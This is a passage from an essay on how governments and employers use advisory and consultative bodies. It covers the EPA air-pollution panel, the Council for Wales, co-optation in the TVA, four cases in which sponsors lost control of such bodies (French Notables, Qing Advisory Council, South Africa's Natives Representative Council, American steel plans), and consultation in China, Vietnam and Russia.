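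The new limit's match with the unofficial panel's advice is weak evidence that the panel influenced it. A draft assessment by EPA staff had already found in 2019 that the existing limit might be too weak to prevent thousands of early deaths a year, and newer studies strengthened the case for lowering it. A Biden administration would probably have done so even if the panel had never met again. More plausibly, the panel had a delayed effect by keeping specialists working on the question and producing a finished argument that others could cite. Health organisations cited it in comments to the EPA that the National Environmental Health Association published. The change of president, which was independent of the panel, mattered more than anything the panel wrote.

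The second Trump administration dismissed the official committee in January 2025. It had said that it would replace the 2024 limit on fine particulate matter through a new rulemaking, but in November it asked the appeals court to cancel the limit. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) explained that a court order would have let the EPA avoid proposing a new rule and inviting public comments. In a new rulemaking, the EPA would also have had to explain any important departure from its scientific committee's recommendations.

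On 26 June 2026 the court upheld the limit. It rejected the argument that the EPA must reassess all the science every time it revises a standard early. That makes early revisions easier for future administrations of any party. A lawyer at the firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the current EPA could now use the quicker procedure to reconsider this limit.

Industry groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August to hear the case (Lotshaw, 2026, *Industries, States Take Soot Rule Fight To Supreme Court*). *Amicus Brief* (Shapiro and Burrus) supports them and argues that wildfire smoke makes the limit impossible to meet in many places. The EPA has not officially named the areas that exceed the limit, though the law requires it to, and states and environmental groups have sued over the delay. States with polluted areas don't have to plan cuts until the EPA names those areas, so the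 advice has affected the standard more than air quality.

### The Council for Wales and Monmouthshire

In the late 1940s some Welsh MPs, including James Griffiths, wanted a Secretary of State for Wales, a cabinet minister with his own department. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, and Aneurin Bevan, the most influential Welsh MP of the time, opposed this. As a compromise, Attlee's Labour government appointed the Council for Wales and Monmouthshire, which first met in 1949. Its 27 members, chaired by the trade union leader Huw T. Edwards, met in private and could only advise.

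Early in 1957 the council recommended appointing a Secretary of State for Wales, which ministers had created the council to avoid doing. That year Parliament also let Liverpool flood the Welsh village of Capel Celyn for a reservoir, although no Welsh MP voted for the plan. Harold Macmillan, the Conservative prime minister, rejected the council's recommendation but appointed a more junior minister of state for Welsh affairs. Edwards and four other members resigned in 1958. Edwards blamed "Whitehallism", meaning control by officials in London, and soon joined the nationalist party Plaid Cymru.

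The resignations did not change Macmillan's mind. Henry Brooke, the minister for Welsh affairs, took the chair himself, so the government was in effect advising itself. The council did little afterwards and closed in 1966. The recommendation may have prompted Macmillan to appoint a junior minister, though anger over Capel Celyn gave him another reason to make a concession.

Labour promised a Secretary of State in its 1959 manifesto and gave the job to Griffiths after winning the 1964 election. The promise came only two years after the council's report, which had given supporters of the post a detailed plan from a body that Labour itself had set up. A delayed effect is therefore plausible. But Griffiths had wanted the post before the council existed, and Plaid Cymru's growth gave Labour a reason to offer Wales something. Labour also had to win an election before it could create the post, and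 its victory had little to do with the council. The effect of Edwards's resignation is harder to assess. Losing a prominent supporter to Plaid Cymru may have worried Labour, but the party could have adopted the plan even if he had stayed.

### Why a successor may accept rejected advice

A new government does not have to admit a mistake to accept advice that the old one refused, and it may even gain by correcting its predecessor's mistake. Opposition parties have few officials to draft policies, so a finished report is more useful to them than to a minister with a department. Advisers can also move into government with the ideas they developed outside it, as Frey did.

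None of this helps if the main parties agree. The Conservative opposition supported Nutt's dismissal, so he could not expect a change of government to help him. David Cameron, who became prime minister in 2010, had sat on the parliamentary committee that recommended moving ecstasy to class B in 2002, but his government left it in class A. A politician's earlier sympathy for a proposal evidently does not reliably predict what he will do once voters can blame him for the result.

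It is hard to show that rejected advice caused a later government's decision, because parties win elections for other reasons and often take office with their own plans. The best evidence would be a detail that the new government took from the advice and would not otherwise have chosen. Neither the Welsh case nor the American one includes a clear example.

A later government can adopt advice that its predecessor rejected, but it cannot undo the harm done in the meantime. Wales waited seven years for its Secretary of State, and the old US air pollution limit stayed in place for more than four years after the unofficial panel advised lowering it. Advisers who oppose something irreversible, such as flooding a village, have to persuade their current sponsor.

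## How consultative bodies escaped the rulers and employers who created them

David Nutt and Christopher Frey tried to influence their governments from outside, but other advisers have changed a sponsor's policies, or helped to bring the sponsor down, while holding the seats it gave them. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the classic study of how an organisation can compromise its own policies to gain support, examines the Tennessee Valley Authority, an agency that the US government created in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and develop a poor region of the South.

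Many powerful people in the region could have treated the TVA as an intruder from Washington, so its leaders promised to work through local institutions. They handed most of their farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, whose agents advised farmers in every county. The colleges were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mainly served better-off farmers.

In return the TVA gained allies who helped to protect its electricity business, but it also sided with them against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers. It gave up much of its plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership because its agricultural partners wanted the land to stay in private hands. Black farmers and the colleges that served them got little from the programme.

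Selznick called this co-optation and distinguished two forms. In formal co-optation, an organisation publicly gives outsiders seats or duties so that it looks legitimate, sharing the work of governing but little of the power. The TVA's county associations of farmers were an example. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives way to people who could seriously damage it, usually without admitting that it has done so. The colleges changed the TVA's policies in this way because they had their own staff, money and friends in Congress. An advisory board begins as formal co-optation, so Selznick's study suggests that it will have little influence unless its members bring power from elsewhere or gain some while they serve.

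Selznick based his account on one agency, the TVA, and other scholars have disputed it. *Power Plays* (SUNY Press), a later reanalysis of the TVA's early years, puts more weight on conflicts within the New Deal and on "ruthless domination". If that is right, some of what Selznick thought the agency gave up to win local support may have resulted from fights among its leaders and allies.

### How a sponsor can lose control

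The colleges were powerful before the TVA approached them. A council whose members have no such power can still turn against its sponsor, by a longer route:

1. The sponsor needs consent. It wants a tax, a law or industrial peace that it cannot easily impose by force.
2. It appoints people with standing, whose consent would carry weight with others.
3. The members meet and learn what the others think, which strengthens them as it does the captains in Myerson's model.
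4. Sessions and minutes give the members a public platform.
5. The members refuse, and everyone can see that the sponsor asked for something it could not get.
6. Every reply costs the sponsor something. A concession invites more demands, punishing the members supports their complaint, and closing the body gives up the consent it was supposed to supply.

The process can stop at any step. A sponsor that doesn't need consent can ignore a refusal, and a sponsor that meets its advisers separately or in secret may never be refused.

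Even when the process is complete, the members may not get what they asked for. They may win their demand, discredit the sponsor, or gain the experience and reputation that make them effective opponents later, and any of these can happen without the others. Those who discredit a sponsor sometimes lose out themselves when it falls.

The following four cases were chosen because rulers or employers lost control of the consultative bodies they had created, so they show how this happens but not how often. Many other rulers and employers have consulted councils for decades without losing control of them, and the consultative bodies of present-day China, Vietnam and Russia have not broken away in any comparable way.

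### The Assembly of Notables, 1787

In August 1786 Charles-Alexandre de Calonne, the French finance minister, told Louis XVI that the state was close to bankruptcy. He proposed a new land tax that nobles and the church would also have to pay, and elected provincial assemblies to help administer it. The high courts, called parlements, had to register new taxes, and their judges could delay a law by protesting against it. Calonne wanted the approval of a body so distinguished that the judges would find it hard to resist. He persuaded Louis to summon an Assembly of Notables, which no French king had done since 1626.

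Louis XVI chose all 144 members of the Assembly of Notables. They included princes, bishops, great nobles, senior judges, royal officials and the mayors of large towns, and they could only advise. The Assembly opened at Versailles on 22 February 1787 and did most of its work in seven committees, each chaired by a prince. Calonne, the finance minister, wanted the members to discuss how to carry out his reform plan, not whether to adopt it. A cartoon of the time mocked this restriction by showing a cook who asks some poultry what sauce they would like to be eaten with, and tells them they are straying from the question when they answer that they do not want to be eaten.

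Many of the Notables accepted that the privileged should pay more, but they objected to a permanent tax with no fixed total and asked to see the accounts. A previous minister, Jacques Necker, had published figures in 1781 showing a surplus, and Calonne was now announcing a deficit of more than 100 million livres. At the end of March, Calonne appealed directly to the public and implied that the Notables were protecting their own money. The appeal united them against him, and Louis dismissed him on 8 April.

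Calonne's eventual successor, Archbishop Loménie de Brienne, had been one of his leading critics in the Assembly of Notables. Brienne let the members see the accounts and brought back a modified plan, but they replied that they had no authority to approve new taxes. One of them, the Marquis de Lafayette, called for a national assembly. Louis XVI sent the Notables home on 25 May 1787.

Calonne had argued that such a large change needed the consent of the country's leading men. The notables turned this argument against the crown by saying that they could not give that consent. In July 1787 the parlement of Paris declared that only the Estates-General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners that had last met in 1614, could give it. Louis XVI exiled the judges and then let them return. In August 1788, with the treasury almost empty, he called the Estates-General for the following May.

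The Notables won their immediate demands by getting rid of Calonne and blocking his tax. Historians long described them as selfish defenders of privilege, but Vivian Gruder argued in *The Notables and the Nation* (2007) that many had come to want limits on royal power and were ready to give up tax exemptions to get them. Whatever their motives, they too soon lost control of events. When Louis recalled them in November 1788 to advise on the Estates-General, most of their committees opposed doubling the number of commoners' deputies, but the government doubled it anyway. In 1789 those deputies declared themselves the National Assembly, which later abolished the nobles' privileges.

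It is hard to say how much the Assembly contributed to the crown's collapse. The parlements would probably have resisted the tax anyway, and the crown was running out of money. But the Assembly made it harder for Louis to blame the resistance on a few obstructive judges, because the public now knew that the deficit was huge and that men he had picked himself would not endorse his plan for closing it.

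### The Qing Advisory Council, 1910 to 1912

The rulers of Qing China created the Advisory Council to prepare the country for a parliament, which their nine-year plan of 1908 scheduled for about 1917. Provincial assemblies, elected by a small number of qualified men, filled half of the council's 200 seats, and the court filled the rest with princes, nobles, officials, scholars and large taxpayers. Members could debate laws, taxes and the budget, but the throne had the final decision. The emperor was a small child, so his father, Prince Chun, decided for him as regent.

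The Council opened in early October 1910, and on 22 October it voted unanimously to petition for an early parliament. The court had appointed half of the voting members, but this did not secure their votes on the most important question. On 4 November the regent promised a parliament in 1913.

The regent might have given way even without the Council. The provincial assemblies had been organising petitions all year, and most provincial governors sent the court a similar request that October. But the Council's vote probably made refusal harder, because he could no longer present the demand as agitation from the provinces.

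The concession did not satisfy the members, and they turned against the Grand Council, the small group of ministers closest to the throne. In November, those ministers had failed to appear for questions about a governor who had bypassed his provincial assembly. On 10 December, 129 of 151 members voted to ask for a cabinet with clearly defined responsibilities. The court replied that such matters were none of their business, and the members discussed asking the court to dissolve their own assembly.

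The members were already becoming less united. On 21 December the first draft of a new petition received 63 of 127 votes, one short of a majority, and passed only after they amended it. At the end of the month, 88 of about 132 members voted to impeach the Grand Councillors. The throne did not reply, and the session closed in January 1911. The members also did not consistently defend liberty. That month they asked the government to ban a newspaper that had compared them to homeless dogs.

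For the next nine months the regent could ignore the Council with few immediate consequences. In May 1911 he appointed a cabinet full of princes, which angered many of the reformers who had hoped to keep the dynasty. Then soldiers in Wuchang mutinied on 10 October, and province after province broke away. The Council met again on 22 October. Within two weeks the court had dismissed the minister responsible for an unpopular plan to nationalise railways, given up the princes' cabinet and accepted a constitution that left the emperor little power. Army commanders near Beijing had made similar demands. The members' arguments were no stronger than they had been in December, so the threat from the troops is a much better explanation of the change. The emperor abdicated in February 1912, and the parliament promised for 1913 never met under his dynasty.

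The Council's clearest success was therefore only a promised date. It probably had more effect by discrediting the court, which refused the requests that moderate reformers made in this official forum. The opposition gained its training largely in the provincial assemblies, and several assembly leaders helped their provinces declare independence in 1911.

### The Natives Representative Council, 1937 to 1951

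South Africa's white Parliament passed a law in 1936 that created the Natives Representative Council and removed African men in the Cape from the common voters' roll. Supporters offered the council as a substitute for those votes. Its 22 members were 12 Africans elected indirectly by African taxpayers, four Africans nominated by the government, and six white officials, one of whom was chairman. The law required the government to consult the council on bills affecting Africans, but Parliament did not have to follow its advice.

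African leaders had fought the law, but a large conference in the 1930s chose to try the council rather than boycott it. Roth (1983), in *Domination by Consent*, examined the three council elections and found that voters in 1937 mostly chose proven, long-standing leaders. Teachers had guided many rural voters, so the authorities barred teachers from doing more than voting in future elections. From 1940 local officials could also appoint the chairmen of the electoral committees. These measures had little visible effect, perhaps because no white person could be present when people voted. In 1942 voters replaced several cautious members with more outspoken ones, including the academic Z. K. Matthews and the physician James Moroka. Most of the elected members now belonged to the African National Congress (ANC).

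The government had its people with standing but did not listen to them. In November 1946 Matthews (1946) set out the members' complaints in a pamphlet, *The Failure of the Natives' representative council*:

- Jan Smuts, the prime minister, had appeared before the council once, at its first meeting in 1937. The minister of native affairs occasionally came to give a speech, and an official warned members to reply only with flattering thanks.
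- Staff recorded the debates word for word, but the minister gave Parliament only the resolutions. No Afrikaans translation of the debates existed, so the public depended on short reports in an unsympathetic press.
- In 1945 the minister refused to refer a major law on Africans in towns, on the grounds that it merely consolidated older laws.
- The same year the government noticed only after a tax bill had reached Parliament that it affected Africans. It summoned the council to Pretoria on a Friday to give advice that a messenger was to deliver in Cape Town on the Monday.
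- The government had promised to recognise African trade unions but had not done so. When the council's own proposals for reforming African representation finally appeared on an agenda, officials withdrew the item.

According to *Zig Zags of opportunism*, members made the point more sharply in session on 14 August 1946, protesting, "We have been asked to operate a toy telephone." The account is hostile and treats them as collaborators who admitted the obvious ten years late.

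The pamphlet and the speeches give only one side's account, and Matthews wrote to justify what the council did next. But many of his complaints concern facts that the government could have checked and denied, such as which bills it had referred. The complaints also match the usual ways a sponsor controls a board, through the agenda, timing and secrecy.

That August, tens of thousands of African miners went on strike near Johannesburg, and police broke it with great violence. The council was meeting in Pretoria, less than 50 miles away. *Working from within*, a history by a former organiser in the Young Communist League, quotes the official minutes. Paul Mosaka, one of the elected members, demanded to know how many miners the police had killed, injured and arrested. The acting chairman would say only that the position was "very much in a state of flux". Albert Luthuli, a chief and fairly new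 member, told the meeting that many of his people had come to see the council's deliberations as a waste of time.

The members then adjourned in protest and called on the government "forthwith to abolish all discriminatory legislation". The vote was unanimous, and the nominated chiefs joined the revolt, as nominated members had in China. One of the chiefs, Mshiyani, told a story about an animal with a black side and a white side that licks both with the same tongue, and concluded that the government should listen to the council.

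The strike made the adjournment dramatic but did not cause it. Roth found that Alfred Xuma, the ANC's president, had written to the members on 26 July about adjourning the next session as a protest. The members had also submitted only 22 motions for the session, compared with over 100 in some earlier years, a warning sign the officials missed. Matthews also denied that the strike alone had provoked a sudden decision. The council had thus given a political movement a national forum for coordinating a protest.

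#### How the government replied

In November 1946 the acting prime minister, Jan Hofmeyr, told the members that their statement had been "violent and exaggerated" and that the laws they objected to protected Africans. He said any change "must necessarily be gradual". The members suspended their work again. In May 1947 Smuts offered a larger council with only African members and some responsibility for running the reserves, the areas of land set aside for Africans. The ANC insisted on direct representation in every legislature, and critics pointed out that the new council would have to enforce laws that a white Parliament would continue to make.

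The members' absence did not obstruct Parliament. They had expected it to, since the law required consultation on bills affecting Africans, but the government had been avoiding that duty for years and nobody made it comply.

They also disagreed with other Africans about what to do next. An emergency ANC conference in October 1946 had voted by 495 to 16, on one participant's count, to boycott all elections under the 1936 Act, but had also told the members to go back and hear the government's answer. *Zig Zags of opportunism* calls this a two-headed monster and argues that the members should have resigned. But a boycott needed support beyond the conference. When the winner of a 1947 parliamentary by-election in the Transkei, a large African reserve, polled his 2,375 voters on the idea, only 144 replied in favour, according to Roth. The ANC soon decided to support the existing members instead,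 and voters re-elected nearly all of them in 1948.

In 1948 the National Party won South Africa's white election and began to introduce apartheid. In January 1949 its officials told the Natives Representative Council that it no longer served a useful purpose. In December 1950 the new minister, Hendrik Verwoerd, forbade the council to discuss politics. The members refused to accept this, and Z.K. Matthews and James Moroka soon resigned. In 1951 Parliament abolished the council and replaced it with tribal authorities that the government would choose.

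#### What the council achieved

The Natives Representative Council did not win its demand for an end to discriminatory laws, which multiplied for decades after it closed. It may have contributed to smaller changes, such as a 1945 law that ended African schools' dependence on a tax that only Africans paid. Members had long asked for more spending on education, but so had others.

The council helped to discredit the government that sponsored it, though mainly among people who had never trusted that government much. *Working from within* argues that the council's record showed that seeking reform from inside was futile, and strengthened the preference for struggle outside official institutions. White voters, who alone could remove the government, did not draw that lesson and replaced Smuts with a party that wanted stricter segregation.

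The council may plausibly have trained an opposition, but the case for this is weaker than it looks. Two of its members, Moroka and Luthuli, became presidents of the ANC in 1949 and 1952, and a third, Matthews, proposed the Congress of the People, which adopted the Freedom Charter in 1955. Moroka later told Roth that membership of the council had carried more prestige than leading any African organisation then did. Yet voters had chosen these men because they were already prominent. The ANC's turn to strikes and boycotts in 1949 came largely from its Youth League, which despised the council, and Xuma lost the ANC presidency partly because he still wanted to take part in the council. The council seems to have made some leaders better known while persuading younger activists that its methods were useless.

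Roth argues that the views of council members in open revolt also let the National Party government judge very accurately how Africans would react to its policies. The government went ahead with apartheid anyway, so knowing about the opposition did not make it more willing to compromise.

### Employee representation in American steel

Employers can lose control in the same way. In June 1933 Congress passed a law promising American workers the right to organise. Steel companies, which had kept unions out for decades, hurried to set up employee representation plans, hoping to show that their workers already had a voice and did not need a union. Workers elected colleagues to discuss safety, working conditions and complaints with managers, but the company wrote the rules, paid the costs and made the final decisions.

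Some of the representatives took the job seriously and found that a local manager could repair a ventilator but could not raise wages, because head office set wages for many mills. The companies had organised the plans mill by mill, so the representatives began to seek out their counterparts at other mills. In 1936 those at Carnegie-Illinois, the largest subsidiary of US Steel, won a joint council for mills in the Pittsburgh area.

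In June 1936 the union leader John L. Lewis launched the Steel Workers Organizing Committee to unionise the steel industry. Its organisers courted the workers' representatives on company-created councils, who already knew the workers' grievances and had an official reason to talk to people across a mill. Elmer Maloy, who represented workers at the Duquesne mill, became chairman of the Pittsburgh council while supporting the union.

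That November, Carnegie-Illinois offered a 10% pay rise and asked the plans' representatives to sign an agreement tying later wages to the cost of living. Their signatures would have let the company present the plans as real collective bargaining. Many refused to sign, and the company gave the rise anyway. In December, representatives from dozens of mills met in Pittsburgh and backed the union.

On 2 March 1937 Carnegie-Illinois recognised the Steel Workers Organizing Committee as the bargaining agent for its members and agreed to another pay rise and a 40-hour week. The representatives had won, and their revolt inside the plans had removed the company's main alternative to a union. But the revolt would probably not have been enough by itself. Franklin Roosevelt had also been re-elected by a landslide, a long sit-down strike had just forced General Motors to recognise a union, and a strike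 would have endangered US Steel's full order books.

Events at the smaller steel companies support that caution. Bethlehem Steel had run a representation plan since 1918 and kept control of it in 1937. That summer, several of these companies defeated a strike during which Chicago police shot and killed ten demonstrators near a Republic Steel mill. They resisted the union until the early 1940s, by which time federal labour rulings and wartime demand had weakened their position.

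### What decided the outcome

| Body | Did members win their demand? | Did they discredit the sponsor? | Did they train an opposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Notables | Yes at first, but nobles then lost their privileges | Yes, by exposing the deficit and refusing to endorse the tax | A little, since a few members, such as Lafayette, became leaders in 1789 |
| Qing Advisory Council | Partly, with an earlier date for a parliament that never met under the dynasty | Probably, among moderate reformers | Mostly in the provincial assemblies that elected half its members |
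| Natives Representative Council | No | Yes among Africans, but not among the white voters who chose the government | Plausibly, though its members were already leaders |
| Steel representation plans | Yes at US Steel, and only years later at other firms | Yes, by showing that the plans were not independent bargaining | Yes, since representatives became union organisers and officials |

Choosing the members protected the sponsors less than they might have expected. Louis XVI picked all the Notables, the Qing court picked half of its Council, and the South African government picked four of the 16 African members. In all three bodies, members chosen by the sponsor joined the refusal. Careful selection may still work in most cases.

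The sponsor's need for consent better explains which bodies escaped control. Louis needed money before the treasury ran out, and US Steel needed to keep its mills running while orders were high. Both faced people who could soon withhold money or labour, or who spoke for people who could. The South African government needed African labour but not African votes, and the council could not stop work in the mines. The Qing regent could ignore his Council until he needed its help to save the dynasty.

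Earlier and contemporary bodies offer a rough check on this explanation. When Louis XIII called an Assembly of Notables in 1626, his minister Cardinal Richelieu also wanted support for reforms. The institution was much the same, but the crown was not about to run out of credit, and the meeting led to no comparable crisis. Bethlehem's plan similarly resembled the one at US Steel. These comparisons are too few and too loose to prove that need was decisive, but they show that rulers and employers do not always lose control of the bodies they create.

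Sponsors can also learn from a revolt. The system that replaced the Natives Representative Council divided Africans by ethnic group among local bodies, so their leaders would no longer meet in one national chamber. *Working from within* quotes the journalist Ruth First, who wrote in January 1949 that the government wanted to remove "the instrument that helps to weld the African people into a whole".

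## How much consultation changes in authoritarian states

The Qing Advisory Council got most of what it wanted only after a mutiny had left the dynasty desperate. The governments of China, Vietnam and Russia also consult councils and assemblies, but they firmly control the police, the army and the budget. They can ignore advice they dislike, so advice changes policy only when the leadership finds it useful and harmless.

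He and Warren (2011), in *Authoritarian deliberation*, explained how consultation can influence an authoritarian government. Democracy includes people in decisions by giving them powers, such as votes and rights. Deliberation is communication in which people influence each other by persuasion. A government can therefore allow deliberation without democracy by keeping the power to decide while letting arguments affect its decisions.

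In a well-known case from 2005, the leaders of Zeguo, a township in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, had a list of about 30 public works but could afford only about a dozen. They invited a random sample of residents to discuss the list. Researchers surveyed the participants before and after, and found that support for sewage treatment had risen. The local congress adopted the residents' 12 favourite projects. The party risked little, because it had drawn up the list that residents chose from.

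Baogang He and Mark Warren thought that consultation in China might either strengthen authoritarian rule or lead towards democracy. China has since moved away from democracy under Xi Jinping, so the first outcome seems more likely so far.

### What Chinese deputies may ask for

China's National People's Congress has nearly 3,000 deputies and the formal power to pass laws, so it is not an advisory board. In practice, it approves what the party leadership puts before it. In Table.Media's *Changhao Wei*, the legal scholar says the congress has never rejected anything. Manion's *Authoritarian Parochialism* describes congresses at every level as typically ratifying policies that a small elite has already worked out, and finds little sign of representation at the national level.

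Deputies can also submit their own proposals, which are the best evidence that they do more than approve government decisions. Truex's *Making Autocracy Work* used data on deputies' backgrounds and proposals to test whether they represent anyone. It compared the proposals with citizens' policy preferences and, according to Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) and related work, found that deputies raised the issues that the people they claimed to represent considered most serious.

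Truex called the system in China's National People's Congress "representation within bounds". Deputies pass on complaints about everyday problems and avoid sensitive political issues, and the government acts on some of their requests. Truex argued that the party keeps deputies within these limits by giving them material benefits, teaching them what it expects and making their careers depend on their behavior. The party learns what people are unhappy about without giving its opponents a platform.

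A match between deputies' proposals and citizens' worries, like an agreement rate, does not measure influence. Comparing the two also cannot show what deputies would have proposed if they had felt free to raise any issue.

More recent reporting describes the same limits. The Diplomat's *Why Did China Amend Its Law Governing Delegates to People's Congresses?* (2025) lists education, the environment, healthcare and employment among the subjects on which the party encourages delegates to convey public opinion. NPC Observer's *May 2025* (2025) reports that national delegates have been proposing fewer bills. That could mean they have less room to act or are using other channels.

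### How a Chinese province answered its advisers

China also has true advisory boards, called People's Political Consultative Conferences, at the national, provincial and local levels. About 60% of their members do not belong to the Communist Party, but the party screens every candidate for loyalty. Government departments must reply to each proposal within five months. Members then rate the reply, and the ratings count in officials' performance reviews. Most Western governments have a weaker duty to respond to their boards, although the Chinese public rarely sees the replies.

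Hainan province did publish them. *Expertise and Responsiveness in People's Political Consultative Conferences* (Wiebrecht, 2024) uses a random sample of 2,473 of the 5,446 proposals submitted there from 2005 to 2019. Many proposals contained several suggestions, so the sample had 9,589 suggestions in total. Three coders graded the government's answer to each suggestion.

| Grade | The government's reply | How common |
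|---|---|---|
| 5 | It has carried out the suggestion since receiving it, or says how and when it will | Second, but far behind grade 4 |
| 4 | It supports the suggestion in vague terms, such as a promise to "explore" it | Most common |
| 3 | It needs to do more research | Rare |
| 2 | It may agree but has no money | Third |
| 1 | It rejects the suggestion | Rare |

Hainan's government followed its advisers most of the time if a promise to "explore" an idea counts as acceptance, but much less often if only firm commitments count. One adviser suggested traffic lights at a junction. The city installed them before the Spring Festival of 2006, but it may have already planned to.

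Suggestions were more likely to receive a firm commitment when the proposal cited existing laws or statistics. Party members did no better than others, and academics did worse than government officials. The conference's leaders received more favourable replies, perhaps because they helped to set its agenda. Wiebrecht concluded that the government values expertise more than status. But members who know the law may also know which requests are easy to grant. The link between expertise and favourable replies also appeared only after Xi took power in 2012.

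Some individual cases provide better evidence of influence. In 2017 a member of the Guangzhou conference proposed including disabled people in pension services for families. The conference brought together the disabled persons' federation and the civil affairs and finance bureaus to negotiate the details, and the civil affairs bureau drafted a plan that satisfied the member. Wiebrecht chose the case as an example of success, so it may not be typical.

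### When Chinese officials say they would listen

Officials may be reluctant to admit that they ignore the public, so Meng, Pan and Yang (*Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation*, 2017) questioned 1,377 provincial and city leaders using a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. One randomly chosen group sees a list of things that might influence a decision and says how many do, but not which. Another group sees the same list with one more item, such as suggestions from citizens.

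The difference between the two averages gives the share of officials who count the extra item. Suppose officials who see the short list count 1.8 items on average and those who see the long list count 2.3. Then about half of the officials count the citizens' suggestions, though nobody can tell which officials do.

Meng and colleagues found that leaders were about as willing to use suggestions from the internet as from formal institutions, unless they saw relations between the state and citizens as hostile. Those who did were less willing to use suggestions from the internet, but just as willing to use those from formal institutions. A state-controlled body may therefore keep its access to officials even when they distrust the public. However, the experiment measured what leaders said they would do, not whether any suggestion changed a policy.

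Tests of how officials behave have mostly counted their replies. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen and colleagues sent online requests to 2,103 Chinese counties. About a third responded, and counties were considerably more likely to respond when the message threatened collective action or a complaint to higher authorities. In *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, Distelhorst and Hou sent more than 1,200 realistic appeals through "Mayor's Mailbox" services and found the services about as responsive as similar ones in democracies.

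Replying to someone is much easier for an official than changing policy. Jiang, Meng and Zhang (2019), in *From Internet to Social Safety Net*, came closer to measuring a change in policy. They analysed more than 900,000 petitions to local leaders and found that a substantial share concerned the problems of poorer people. They also linked larger numbers of petitions to greater emphasis on welfare and wider coverage of a programme for people on low incomes. The petitioners were not board members, but the result suggests that information from citizens can affect how a strong government spends money.

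### The publicity experiment in Vietnam's assembly

In Vietnam, delegates to the National Assembly question ministers in televised sessions twice a year. Transcripts were already public in 2010, but they came in files of 200 pages or more, so few people could tell what their own delegate had done. In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) tested what would happen if people could easily find this out.

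Malesky and colleagues randomly selected 144 delegates and left 318 others as a comparison group. VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper, gave each of the 144 a web page with transcripts and a scorecard. The scorecard showed how many questions the delegate had asked, how many were critical of the government, and how this compared with other delegates. This section of the site drew 1.3 million page views in its first four months. The researchers then compared how each group's behaviour changed between the November 2009 and June 2010 sessions.

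On average, the pages had no detectable effect on how many questions delegates asked or how critical those questions were, but the results differed by province. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, which had about 8 internet subscriptions per 100 residents, the model predicted that delegates with pages would ask about one question fewer than the comparison group and that the critical share of their questions would be about 12 percentage points lower. At the average level of about 1.3 subscriptions per 100 residents, the same estimates imply almost no effect.

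In provinces with more internet users, delegates with pages made slightly more speeches about draft laws, which is safer because such speeches rarely embarrass a minister. Publicity seems to have moved some of them from criticism to visible but harmless work, rather than simply making them withdraw from public life.

Delegates with pages were also 9.5 percentage points less likely to be renominated for the 2011 election, though the statistical evidence was fairly weak. Officials control the nominations, and Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had caused the difference. They suspected that leaders had punished delegates who kept asking questions in public, but called the evidence tentative.

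The finding about criticism is also uncertain. The researchers chose the delegates at random but could not assign internet access at random, and Vietnam's two largest cities differ from the rest of the country in many ways. The estimates accounted for wealth and population, but other differences may remain. The effects were smaller when the researchers used all five earlier sessions as the baseline. Anderson took a more favourable view of transparency in *Sunshine works*, a comment published by the World Bank.

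### Why publicity strengthens some advisers and silences others

Publicity makes it politically harder for a British minister to reject the Low Pay Commission's advice, because voters and Parliament can see the disagreement. In Vietnam, public disagreement mainly hurts the delegate. Party leaders can tolerate criticism that few people hear, and may learn from it, but they want the public to think the assembly agrees with them, and they decide which delegates may stand again. In the two-audience model, the delegate can therefore be frank with the leadership only in private.

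Publicity can still work in an authoritarian state if the speaker does not depend on the official he embarrasses. *Citizen Participation and Government Accountability* describes a national experiment in China in which people appealed to regulators about firms that had broken pollution standards. Public appeals on social media reduced the firms' later violations by 60%, while private appeals had much less effect. The people who complained had no advisory seats to lose, and they did not threaten the central government's authority because they were asking officials to enforce a rule it already supported.

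The Vietnamese experiment does not directly show how an advisory board would behave, because the National Assembly has formal legislative powers. In June 2010 it refused to approve a $56 billion high-speed railway, with 42% against and 38% in favour. It had never before rejected a measure sponsored by the prime minister or president. The refusal delayed the project until November 2024, when the assembly approved a similar railway.

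The question sessions are closer to advice, since delegates can press a minister but do not make policy there. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that publishing each member's record can discourage criticism if the sponsor controls reappointment. It did not test a joint report, which would make it harder to single out one critic.

### Russia's Presidential Human Rights Council

Russia's president appoints and can dismiss the members of the Presidential Council for Civil Society and Human Rights. In 2011 the council still had considerable freedom. Dmitry Medvedev, then president, wanted a reputation as a reformer, and the council included well-known critics of the police and courts. The lawyer Mikhail Fedotov chaired it.

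In July 2011 the council reported to Medvedev on Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who had accused officials of taking part in a $230 million fraud and had died in custody in 2009. It found that officials he had accused were involved in the case against him, that he had not received proper medical care, and that guards had probably beaten him shortly before his death.

Investigators charged two prison doctors that summer, but the council's report may not have been the reason. Medvedev had already ordered an inquiry and dismissed about 20 prison officials in 2009, and the investigators had announced their own finding of poor medical care just before the report came out. Neither doctor was convicted. In 2013, more than three years after Magnitsky died, a Moscow court convicted him of tax evasion.

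The report was more useful to Russia's critics abroad. The US Congress cited the council's findings in the Magnitsky Act of 2012, which imposed sanctions on people linked to Magnitsky's death. Senators had introduced the bill before the council reported, so the council did not cause the law. But because the findings came from the president's own advisers, the Russian government could not easily dismiss them as foreign propaganda.

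In December 2011 the council presented a report on the second conviction of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the former head of the oil company Yukos. Nine Russian and foreign experts had examined the case, and the council recommended overturning the verdict. The courts shortened his sentence but upheld the conviction. Vladimir Putin, who had returned to the presidency in May 2012, pardoned him in December 2013. German mediation and the approaching Winter Olympics in Sochi explain the pardon better than the council's two-year-old report does.

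Some of the experts suffered for their advice. Investigators searched homes and offices for evidence that Khodorkovsky's associates had paid for the conclusions. They questioned the economist Sergei Guriev, one of the nine, and seized his emails. He left for France in 2013. The experts had less protection than the council's members, and their treatment probably discouraged others from contributing to later reports.

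Putin kept the council but changed its membership:

- Several prominent members left around the time of his return, including the veteran human rights campaigner Lyudmila Alexeyeva, who came back in 2015.
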